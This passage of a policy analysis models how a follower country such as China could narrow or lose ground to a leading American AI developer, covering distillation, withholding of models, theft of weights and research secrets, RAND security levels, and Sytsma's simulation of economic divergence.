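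Distillation can also be fast. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026. Anthropic had unveiled Fable 5 only about five weeks earlier, and the model was offline for at least two of those weeks. Most of K3's training must have happened before Fable 5 was unveiled, so Moonshot added some of Fable 5's skills to a nearly finished model in those five weeks. This doesn't show that a follower could halve the whole gap every five weeks, as it would have to once progress is ten times faster.

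At that pace, a threefold saving would be worth only three weeks. Distillation would have to become much more effective to hold the gap steady. It might, because stronger models can produce better training material and AI agents could automate collecting and checking it. The follower would still have to train its model on its own chips.

Blocking distillation looks difficult. The agencies recommend that American companies share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. 龙 reports in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？* that a former Anthropic researcher told The Information, a technology news site, that stopping it completely was "basically impossible". Partial success might not change much. In Gan's model, halving the copying rate lengthens the time a follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped advancing from 12 months to 14.9. Copying is slow in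 the final stretch anyway, and most of the follower's progress there comes from its own research.

### Testing the fast follower

In Parker Whitfill's example, a fast follower buys access to the leader's newest model, GPT-8, and uses it to develop the next one. In the growth equation, this makes the follower's AI researchers as good as the leader's, although its own software is worse. If it also has as many AI researchers and experiments as the leader, its software improves faster because it has easier improvements left to make. With Chan and colleagues' values, a follower whose software is 2.5 times worse would improve about 2.5 times as fast.

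The Chinese follower has fewer chips, however, and paying for GPT-8 does not give it more experiments. Suppose its research effort is a fifth of the leader's. The gap then settles at

ratio = 5^r

which is about 9 if r is 1.39 and 5 if r is 1. A ninefold gap is large, but without access the gap would keep growing for as long as the leader accelerated. Whitfill is therefore right that access to the leader's newest model can stop a runaway lead.

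Overtaking the leader is much less likely. Once the follower draws level, it has nothing left to copy, so it can pass the leader only if its own research is faster. In Gan's model, a follower at the leader's level does research at 13% of the leader's full speed, so the leader would have to slow down by more than 87% to be overtaken. A follower with as many chips as the leader could overtake more easily, and Whitfill's point about the follower's lower costs would then matter, because it could spend the savings on more research.

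The usual reply to Whitfill is that the leader will not sell GPT-8. It could instead sell a weaker general model, a strong model for a narrow purpose, or finished products that AI made. It could also limit how much work outsiders can buy. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models, partly so that competitors cannot train on it.

Even a short delay in selling models would be effective once progress is fast. Suppose the leader uses each model for three months before selling it. At Chan and colleagues' starting pace, the leader's software is 1.6 times as good as the version the follower can buy. At ten times that pace, it is about 100 times as good, and the AI researchers the follower hires are behind by as much progress as would have taken two and a half years at the starting pace.

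Withholding their best models does little unless all the leading American developers do it. If Anthropic kept its best model to itself while OpenAI sold one that was a month behind, the follower would buy OpenAI's. The relevant delay is how far the best model on sale anywhere lags behind the best model in use inside any American company.

### What withholding costs

Governments have already shown they can impose a delay. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that in June Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after unveiling them, to comply with an order that barred foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the US government had approved. An executive order that month also set up a voluntary process for the government to examine new models for up to 30 days before release. The stated reason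 was cybersecurity, but the measures also slow a foreign follower.

These delays were short, and OpenAI objected to making them permanent, but safety concerns could cause longer ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies worry that their newest models are too dangerous ever to release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about that report, adds that some staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and others are debating whether to train new ones at all. If the companies stopped training new models, the American lead would shrink.

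The most obvious cost of withholding a model is lost revenue. Anthropic took in about $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier, and selling API access to its models is a core part of its business. A company that held back its newest model could still sell older ones, but customers might leave for an American rival that held back less. 龙 expects that Anthropic would face a large antitrust investigation if it kept its best technology for its own products, to the disadvantage of customers who compete with it.

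Customers also lose the use of the model, including for defence. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Firefox's makers then fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. A limited release like this keeps some of the benefit, denies most outsiders access, and gives distillers fewer accounts to hide among.

Besides slowing the follower, withholding frees many chips. Customers used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A company that stopped serving customers could roughly double its research compute, and if λ is 1, it would do research twice as fast after full automation. For a few months, that might be worth more than the lost sales.

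A leading developer probably could not afford to withhold its best models for several years, because revenue helps pay for the next generation of chips. In 2019 Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" and live for about five years on money from investors, parent companies or governments, as DeepMind had done without ever making a profit. A leading developer now needs far more chips than DeepMind did, so doing the same would require enormous outside funding. Companies are therefore most likely to withhold their best models if they expect the acceleration to be short and steep, which is also when a few months' delay hurts the follower most.

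## Allowing for theft of models and research secrets

Copying narrows the capability gap a little each month. If the follower stole the leader's best model, much of the gap would close at once, and then the gap would start to grow again. In the copying equation, a theft cuts the gap D once and leaves the monthly rate κ unchanged.

### What stolen weights give the follower

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a follower that steals a model can run and fine-tune it without doing any R&D of its own. If the model can do AI research, the follower gets AI researchers as good as the leader's were on the day of the theft. Unlike a paying customer, the follower can use them however it likes, and the leader can't cut off its access.

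A stolen model is a copy of what the leader had on the day of the theft, when the leader's next model is already in training. Theft of the model also doesn't give the follower more chips, so a country with a fifth of the leader's chips can run only a fifth as many copies. Nor does it give the follower the data, code and training methods that produced the model. The follower could infer some of this from the weights, but would have to work out the rest before it could train a better model from scratch.

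### A theft at month 9

The next table illustrates the effect of a theft, using Chan and colleagues' accelerating path. The leader automates its research at month 0 with a six-month lead. By month 9 its software level is 7.4, while a follower with equal chips has reached 1.7. The follower then steals the leader's model. The table compares the two at month 12, when the leader has reached 26.

| What happens at month 9 | Follower's level at month 12 | Ratio at month 12 | Lag at month 12 |
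|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, equal chips | 3.1 | 8.4 | 6 months |
| Theft, but the follower cannot build on the model | 7.4 | 3.6 | 3 months |
| Theft, and it builds with a fifth of the leader's compute | 9.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 months |
| Theft, and it builds with equal compute and full use of the model | 26 | 1 | None |

The third case sets λ at 1, so a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute moves at a fifth of its speed. In three months, the follower makes the progress that took the leader about 18 days. With λ at 1.4, it would move at a tenth of the speed and the ratio would be 3.2. A follower short of chips therefore gains a lot from the theft but makes little progress afterwards. Since the leader also has five times the chips, it has more than 14 times as much AI labour as the follower at month 12.

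The last two cases favor the follower, because they assume it can improve the stolen model as easily as the leader can. The follower might instead have to start from its own training methods, at level 1.7, and use the stolen AI researchers to improve them. With equal chips, it would then need two to three months to match the stolen model, so it would have improved little on that model by month 12. With a fifth of the chips, it would need well over a year to match it.

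### Repeated thefts

A follower that keeps stealing the newest model can never fall further behind than the leader's progress since the last theft:

largest ratio = leader's level now / leader's level at the last theft

If the follower steals a model every three months, it is never more than three months behind. But the leader makes more progress in each successive three months, so the ratio just before a theft rises from 1.9 at month 6 to 3.6 at month 12 and 14 at month 15. To keep the ratio at month 15 down to 3.4, the follower would have to steal a model every month.

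Espionage may not speed up that much. In RAND's descriptions of attackers, a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency has about a year, and a top-priority one has several years. If the acceleration lasts a year, there might be time for only one or two thefts. But agencies could prepare years in advance, and AI hackers could speed up attacks as well as defences.

If the follower can steal only once, timing matters. In the example, a follower with equal chips that stole the model at month 6 but could not build on it would be no better off at month 12, because its own research would have taken it just as far by then. A theft at month 11 would leave a ratio of only 1.6. But the leader may improve its security while the follower waits. If software eventually reaches a limit, a theft after that point would close the software gap for good.

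### Stolen research secrets

Research secrets are much easier to steal than model weights. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that a month's most important algorithmic secrets would fit into ten kilobytes of text, or a few pages. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Dean also estimates that about 1,000 employees of the leading American company had broad access to its secrets in 2024, and that many could probably reproduce them from memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an idea's value has little to do with how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, for example, is simple enough to leak in a casual conversation.

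A stolen method can also stay useful for longer than a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training with human feedback, which made chatbots much more useful. Someone who stole the technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues for protecting secrets first because the weights of an old model like GPT-4 hardly matter, while developers are already working out the methods that will produce far more powerful systems.

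The follower still needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal American secrets, but these help Russia little because it has no major AI project.

Stolen secrets also take effect later than stolen weights. If the follower steals the leader's whole recipe at month 9 and needs three months to train a model, it reaches the leader's month-9 level at month 12. The ratio is then 3.6, the same as if the follower had stolen weights it could not build on, but it also knows how to train the next model. If it has a fifth of the leader's chips and devotes the same share of them to training, the run takes 15 months instead of three.

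Most secrets probably leak a few at a time, so these leaks count as part of κ. The AI Futures Project says that AI companies in both countries constantly take one another's algorithmic advances by spying, hiring staff and studying products, and that this keeps them all within about a year of each other.

### China steals a model and still trails

In the *AI 2027* scenario, China starts about six months behind. In February 2027 it steals the weights of Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of the leading American company's algorithmic progress. The company notices the theft, and the US government helps it tighten security. The government also launches cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but they do no serious immediate damage.

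By August, the Chinese project is using the stolen model and has trained it further. The project still progresses only half as fast as the American company, mainly because it has half as much compute. It is two months behind, and its AI speeds up research tenfold, compared with 25-fold for the American company.

The growth equation gives a similar result. A follower that catches up and then progresses at half the leader's speed is three months behind after six months. China does slightly better in the scenario, perhaps because a spy keeps sending it secrets, including the design of Agent-2's successor.

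The capability gap has grown even though the lag has fallen from six months to two. Before the theft, AI sped up the leading company's algorithmic progress roughly 1.5 to 3 times, so a six-month lag equaled 9 to 18 months of progress at the pace without AI. Between June and August, the speed-up rises from 10 times to 25 times, so a two-month lag equals between 20 and 50 months.

The scenario is a forecast in story form, and this result depends on China stealing only one model. China's leaders think they may get only one chance, because the Americans would notice the theft and improve their security. Stealing another model in August would have eliminated the two-month lag, at least for a while.

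### How secure the leading models are

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a company could stop. The table follows Dean's summary.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget | Attacker's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | – |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | – |
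| 3 | Major criminal groups and disgruntled insiders | Up to $1 million | About 10 |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million | About 100 |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | About 1,000 |

Dean counts a company as meeting a security level if it has a 95% chance of defeating the kind of attacker that level covers over two months. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for the security of their model weights at the end of 2024, and thought Google might be at level 3. The summary of *AI 2027* concluded that no American project was on track to be secure against nation-states by 2027.

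Those judgements date from April 2025, and outsiders have little new information for updating them. *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that nobody publicly states where companies stand. In an anonymous poll that Dean cites, people at AI security workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. The poll shows that specialists had little confidence in the companies' defences, but it doesn't record actual thefts.

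The best-known public theft cases of 2026 involve secrets. In January, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information to benefit China (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). A judge threw out part of the conviction in August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison for taking secrets about AI supercomputing (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The United States then sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

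In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in a meeting room where executives discussed unpublished research and strategy. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that staff found the device about two days after he allegedly installed it. He is charged with intercepting conversations, not stealing a model. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026).

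Anthropic, which has an incentive to stress Chinese wrongdoing, does not mention stolen weights either when it explains how China has kept up. This is only weak evidence that China has not been relying on them, because a victim may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about one. The past is also a poor guide because the incentive to steal could grow. A model that a follower could match in six months may not justify a billion-dollar operation to steal it, but a model that can automate AI research might, and only level 5 is meant to stop such an operation.

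### What tighter security costs the leader

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice, so they burden a company little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a company could also reach level 3 and still be recognisable as a company. At levels 4 and 5, protecting secrets could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers would also know less about one another's work, because the main defence is to keep each secret among as few people as possible. The AI Futures Project warns that if a company moved its researchers to a military base and banned their phones, many would quit.

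Weights are easier than secrets to protect without disrupting research, because a company can keep them in a few secure places. A company could therefore protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets only at level 2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this reasonable if the company thinks spies are more likely to target the weights. This combination would make a sudden jump less likely, but ideas would still leak steadily.

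Automation should make secrets easier to keep, since fewer people need to know them. Dean forecasts that the number of employees with privileged access will fall from about 2,000 to 200 in 2027 and then to 100, and assumes that between 0.5% and 1% of them leak to the other side. At 1%, 2,000 employees would include about 20 leakers. If each person leaks independently, 100 employees would still have a 63% chance of including at least one.

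Even a small slowdown can shrink the lead substantially when progress accelerates. On Chan and colleagues' path, if security slows the leader by 10% all year while a follower with equal chips keeps its usual pace, the ratio at month 12 without theft is 4.6 instead of 8.4. This is because the leader misses roughly the last month of progress, which is the fastest. If security slowed the leader by 15%, the ratio would be 3.6, the same as after a month-9 theft that the follower could not build on. A larger slowdown would be worth accepting only if the follower could use the stolen model well. If the follower could use it fully, the leader would be better off accepting any slowdown below 50%. These thresholds assume that theft is certain without the extra security and impossible with it, so the acceptable slowdown is smaller in practice.

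The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore calls for data-centre standards designed to preserve productivity. The work also has to start early. Dean estimates that even a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to raise the protection of weights from level 3 to level 5. A leader that waited to start until it had automated its research would finish around month 12, three months after the theft in the worked case. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach level 5.

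## A simulation of two competing blocs with leads of 3 to 24 months

The calculations so far compare the two countries' AI software. But better AI also raises a country's income, and that income pays for more chips, so a lead could grow even without an intelligence explosion. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND economist Sytsma (2026) simulates both effects for a leading bloc and a follower. The 4,000 runs use head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. In about half of the runs, income per person in the leading bloc reached at least 100 times that of the other bloc within 20 years.

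That share depends mostly on one input, which describes whether a technological lead feeds its own growth. Sytsma's range for this input makes such feedback more likely than not, and the calculation behind the top of the range is flawed.

### Three gaps that feed one another

The simulation follows three gaps between the leader and the follower:

- the technology gap, X, in how much each worker produces, whether human or AI;
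- the deployment gap, Z, in how much AI labour each economy uses per person;
- the hardware gap, H, in how much AI labour each side's chips, data centres and power supply can support.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, like D in the copying equation. A gap of 0 means the two sides are level, 0.69 means a twofold ratio, and 4.6 means a hundredfold ratio.

Sytsma's equations use λ and β, which already have other meanings here, so f and b replace them:

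yearly change in X = head start + f_X · X + b · (Z or H, whichever is smaller)

yearly change in Z = head start + f_Z · Z + ρ · X − τ · (Z − H, if Z is larger)

yearly change in H = head start + f_H · H + μ · Y

Y is the income gap, also in logarithms. The head start is a temporary push that widens each gap at first and then fades.

The most important input is f_X, the technology feedback. If it is negative, the technology gap shrinks by itself because the follower copies the leader. If it is positive, the gap grows faster as it gets larger, as in an intelligence explosion. The next term, b, represents learning from use, because AI systems that do more work produce more data for improving them. The equation takes the smaller of Z and H because only AI labour that the chips can support counts.

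In the second equation, ρ describes how strongly better technology encourages wider use. Deployment gaps otherwise fade as the follower adopts AI too, so f_Z is always negative. If the leader's deployment outgrows its hardware advantage, the τ term holds deployment back. In the third equation, μ describes how much of a higher income goes into chips and data centres. Hardware advantages also fade without new investment, so f_H is always negative.

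### From a capability gap to an income gap

The income gap combines technology, AI labour and ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines:

Y = 0.3 · capital gap + 0.7 · (X + Z)

If hardware is scarce, H replaces Z. The 0.3 is capital's usual share of income. Sytsma assumes AI can do any work that people can, so AI labour simply adds to human labour.

A large capability gap can therefore produce a small income gap if AI still does little of the work. On Chan and colleagues' accelerating path, a six-month lead makes the leader's software 8.4 times as good by month 12. In an illustrative case where both countries have the same number of chips per person and use them all to run AI workers, the leader's AI would then do 8.4 times as much work per person as the follower's. If the follower's AI does a tenth as much work as its people, the follower's total labour is 1.1 times its human labour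 and the leader's is 1.84 times, so the leader has only 1.7 times as much labour per person. If the follower's AI does ten times as much work as its people, the totals are 11 and 85 times human labour, so the leader has 7.7 times as much labour per person.

Income can also take a long time to respond. If the leader's buildings and machines stay the same at first, the labour ratios of 1.7 and 7.7 become income ratios of 1.4 and 4.2. The rest of the gain comes as the leader builds more. Sytsma simulates this process with fast and slow capital. With fast capital, investment matches the new productivity at once. With slow capital, it adjusts only as fast as old capital wears out, 7% to 12% a year, and half of the adjustment takes 8 to 14 years.

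If AI and people are not perfect substitutes, extra AI labour adds less for as long as human work still matters. Sytsma finds that this changes the size and timing of the income gap, but that the gap could still be very large.

International trade in goods and services, which the simulation leaves out, could weaken the link between capability and income even more. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that AI labour is most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American AI systems might teach German workers to build robots in German factories. The robots would be in Germany, and if several American companies competed for the business, the German firms could keep most of the gains. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the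 rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

### What makes a gap widen

Once the head start has faded, the feedbacks determine whether the gaps close or keep growing. Within Sytsma's ranges for the other inputs, any positive f_X makes the gaps grow.

If f_X is negative, the gaps can still grow through what Sytsma calls a development flywheel. Wider use improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. When chips are plentiful, this loop beats the follower's catch-up if

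b · ρ > f_X · f_Z

For example, if f_X is −0.15 and f_Z is −0.2, the right-hand side is 0.03, so values of 0.2 for both b and ρ are enough.

When chips are scarce, the leader has to buy more before it can use more AI. The loop then runs from income to hardware, from hardware to learning, and from learning back to income. With fast capital, it widens the gaps if

b · μ > f_X · (f_H + μ)

With f_X still at −0.15, f_H at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, b has to be above 0.45. A chip shortage therefore makes divergence harder, but it can also protect the leader, because the follower cannot afford as many chips.

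Neither condition depends on the length of the head start. A longer head start makes the initial gap larger, but it doesn't change whether the gap then grows or shrinks.

### What the simulation found

Sytsma drew the inputs at random 500 times for each combination of head start and capital regime. During the head start, each of the three gaps received a push of between 0 and 1 a year. The second column of the table shows the technology ratio that an average push of 0.5 a year would produce on its own. The other columns give Sytsma's results.

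| Head start | Technology ratio after an average push | Gap closes, fast capital | Gap closes, slow capital | 100-fold income gap by year 20, fast capital | 100-fold income gap by year 20, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 1.3 | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 1.6 | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 2.7 | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

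The gap closes in about a fifth of runs regardless of the head start, as the conditions above imply. The small differences between head starts are about what chance would produce with 500 draws.

In the remaining runs, the gap grows but does not reach 100-fold in time. Sytsma reports that the leader's income in these runs is on average only about 30% higher after 20 years, which is surprisingly little given that this group could include any ratio up to 100. A gap that grows without limit may therefore hardly matter for decades.

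Lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raises the chance of a hundredfold income gap by only 16 to 20 percentage points, because many runs have time to reach that gap either way. Under the technology equation, with f_X at 0.5 and no contribution from the other loops, an average three-month head start would take about seven years to grow into a hundredfold technology gap, and an average 24-month head start would take about three.

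These head starts measure how long the leader receives the push, not how many months the follower is behind. The resulting gap also depends on how strong the push is. In the earlier calculations, a six-month lead starts with a software ratio of 2.5, which is closest to the 24-month row. If only half of software progress counts towards technology in general, as Sytsma assumes elsewhere, the 12-month row is closest. Reading the six-month row as a forecast for today's American lead would therefore probably understate the starting gap.

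For a hundredfold income gap to open in 20 years from a level start, the leader's income has to grow about 26% a year faster than the follower's. With a gap that large and equal populations, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income. The exact threshold matters little, since lowering it to 50-fold adds only about one percentage point to the share of runs that reach it. Runs on the way to 100-fold are usually accelerating so fast that they get from 50-fold to 100-fold quickly.

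An accompanying article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap when the technology feedback is positive, and about 14.5 years when it is not. The fastest runs take three years. The software gaps in the earlier examples often peak within a year, so a software lead could appear and disappear before much of this economic process had taken place.

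### How much the technology feedback matters

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive f_X. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the development flywheel drove only two. The flywheel rarely drives the gap because growing deployment soon runs short of chips, after which reinvestment takes over.

The 96% overstates the role of an intelligence explosion because Sytsma counts a run as one whenever f_X is above zero, however small, and acknowledges that other loops may also contribute. If hardware is scarce, capital is fast and every other input is in the middle of its range, the logarithm of the gap eventually grows by about 9% a year when f_X is zero and 13% a year when f_X is 0.05. The other loops account for most of the growth in both cases, but Sytsma would count the second as an intelligence explosion.

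Positive values of f_X were also more likely from the start, because Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. That means 62.5% of the draws, or about 2,500 of the 4,000, should be positive. About 78% of the runs with a positive f_X reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. This comparison is more informative than the 96% figure, and it confirms that the technology feedback matters a great deal.

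It also lets readers recalculate the headline result for other beliefs about f_X. If a positive value were as likely as a negative one, and the draws on each side of zero stayed the same, the share of runs with a hundredfold gap would fall from 51% to about 42%. If the chance of a positive value were one in five, the share would be about 20%. Sytsma presents the simulations as a way to explore what could happen under deep uncertainty, not as a forecast, so these shares are not probabilities.

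### Where the range came from

Sytsma based the upper limit of 0.50 on Forethought's estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. That is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms. Forethought guessed that full automation might shorten the doubling time to a month or two, which would make progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma took a value of four and made two more assumptions: half of software progress matters for technology in general, and a quarter of the extra speed remains as a lasting gap after the follower has copied what it can. The calculation is then

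0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53

which Sytsma rounded down to 0.50.

Each assumption changes the answer considerably. In Forethought's later model, the median initial speed-up in software is eightfold instead of fourfold, with a range of 2 to 32. With those values, the same formula would give a central value of 1.2 and a range of about 0.2 to 5.4. Sytsma cites evidence that software accounts for roughly half of AI progress, but none for the assumption that a quarter survives copying.

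The more serious problem is that the formula calculates how fast the gap grows, while f_X describes how much a gap adds to its own growth. If the leader's technology improves faster than the follower's by 0.5 a year, the gap widens by 0.5 a year whatever its size. In the simulation, an f_X of 0.5 widens a gap of 0.25 at a rate of 0.125 a year and a gap of 4 at a rate of 2 a year, so a steady speed advantage becomes an accelerating one. The formula's result would fit better in the equation's head-start term.

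It would also belong there only while the leader alone had automated its research, which is the case the formula describes. With a six-month lead, that period would last six months, but the simulation keeps f_X constant for 20 years.

A large initial speed-up also does not show that f_X is positive. If r is below 1, the gap between two developers with equal chips still shrinks once both have automated AI research.

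### Comparing it with the copying condition

The copying condition gives another way to estimate f_X, because (λ−β) · g − κ plays the same role as f_X when the gap between developers is small and they have equal chips. The next table shows the yearly value of this expression in several of the earlier cases, first without copying and then with Gan's copying rate of 10.6% a month.

| Case | Without copying | With copying at Gan's rate |
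|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' values, at the starting pace | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Chan and colleagues' values, at ten times that pace | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| Tadepalli's r of 1.07 with λ at 1, at the starting pace | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| Tadepalli's r of 1.07 with λ at 1, at ten times that pace | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| r of 0.7 with λ at 1 and a doubling time of one month | −3.6 | −4.8 |

Most of these values lie outside Sytsma's range of −0.30 to 0.50, some far above it and some far below. If copying also became ten times as fast in the second case, the value would be about −5.5 instead of 5.9. So the range looks too narrow for AI software, but widening it would not necessarily make large gaps more common.

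The lower limit is especially hard to reconcile with recent AI competition. At −0.30 a year, half of a gap disappears in 2.3 years, compared with about six and a half months at Gan's rate. Sytsma based the lower limit on research into how quickly technical knowledge becomes obsolete, for which 15% a year is a standard assumption. That assumption is a poor guide to how quickly one AI developer can learn from another, though it may suit the technology of a whole economy, where a follower has to rebuild factories and retrain workers as well as copy software.

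The feedbacks from deployment have even less evidence behind them. Sytsma drew b and ρ evenly from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that neither has a precedent. Even a b of 0.5 is strong. If the leader deployed 2.7 times as much AI per person, and had the chips to run it, learning from use alone would make its technology improve about 65% more than the follower's in a year.

### Intervening after the gap has opened

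Sytsma also tested whether the follower could use either of two packages of measures to prevent a hundredfold gap once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" limits the leader's access to advanced chips, its supply chains and its ability to build infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, government purchasing rules and limits on access to platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each package prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20, among runs that would otherwise have reached one.

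| Measure | Strength | Prevented, positive technology feedback | Prevented, no positive technology feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

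With positive technology feedback, even strong denial usually fails, and when it does, it delays the hundredfold gap by an average of only 1.3 years. Without that feedback, strong denial usually works, although the last column is based on only about 80 runs.

The results in the third column are weak partly because the measures are small. Strong denial lowers f_X by 0.06, while the average positive draw is 0.25. Only about one positive draw in eight is small enough for strong denial to make it negative. In the simulation, modest restrictions can't stop strong self-reinforcement, but a policy that changed f_X by more could do much better.

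Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with positive feedback, where strong denial succeeds about a quarter of the time if it starts early enough. The other runs support the conclusion less well, because strong denial works about equally well in them over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

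The results are hard to apply to the United States and China because the follower in the simulation restricts the leader, whereas today the leader has more control over the supply of chips. American export controls resemble full-stack denial, but the United States uses them to stay ahead. China could not easily cut American developers off from advanced chips, so strong denial by the follower may not be realistic.

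### Growth without a limit

The technology gap in the simulation can grow without limit. If f_X is 0.5 and the gap starts at 0.25, its logarithm reaches about 5,500 after 20 years, which corresponds to a ratio with roughly 2,400 digits. No physical economy could open such a gap, and software would reach its limits long before then. Grouping all results above 100-fold hides these absurd values, but the unlimited growth also helps runs reach 100-fold.

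Sytsma suggests in a footnote that one remedy is to let the follower catch up more strongly as the gap widens. A larger gap leaves more to copy and gives the follower a stronger incentive to copy it. This change would make divergence less common and turn some unlimited gaps into very large but finite ones.

The effect could be large enough to change the main result. Suppose, for example, that f_X starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.1 each time the logarithm of the technology gap rises by 1. Without a contribution from the other loops, the gap then stops growing at about 150-fold. If f_X falls by 0.2 each time instead, the gap stops at about 12-fold, far below the threshold.

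It is unclear whether catch-up strengthens in this way. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that AI developers improve more in the skills where they lag. But with the quality of a developer's previous model held constant, a stronger rival does not predict a better new model. Developers may catch up because improvements come more easily where they are weak, rather than because they learn from the leader. The finding also doesn't show that the follower closes a larger fraction of a larger gap, which the footnote's remedy requires.

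Another simplification probably makes the leader's advantage too small. Sytsma leaves out the direct effect of chips on research because it is hard to separate from their effect on deployment. Extra chips therefore improve technology in the simulation only by letting the leader use more AI in its economy. In the earlier calculations, extra chips sped up the leader's research, which lengthened its lead.

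The simulation also assumes that AI systems stay under control and do what their operators intend. It leaves out alliances and military power.

Finally, the leader starts all 4,000 runs ahead or level in technology, deployment and hardware, but in reality each side may lead in some of these. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the accompanying article, suggests that China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale could give it an advantage even without the best models. In Sytsma's equations, a Chinese lead in deployment would narrow the American lead in technology through learning from use.
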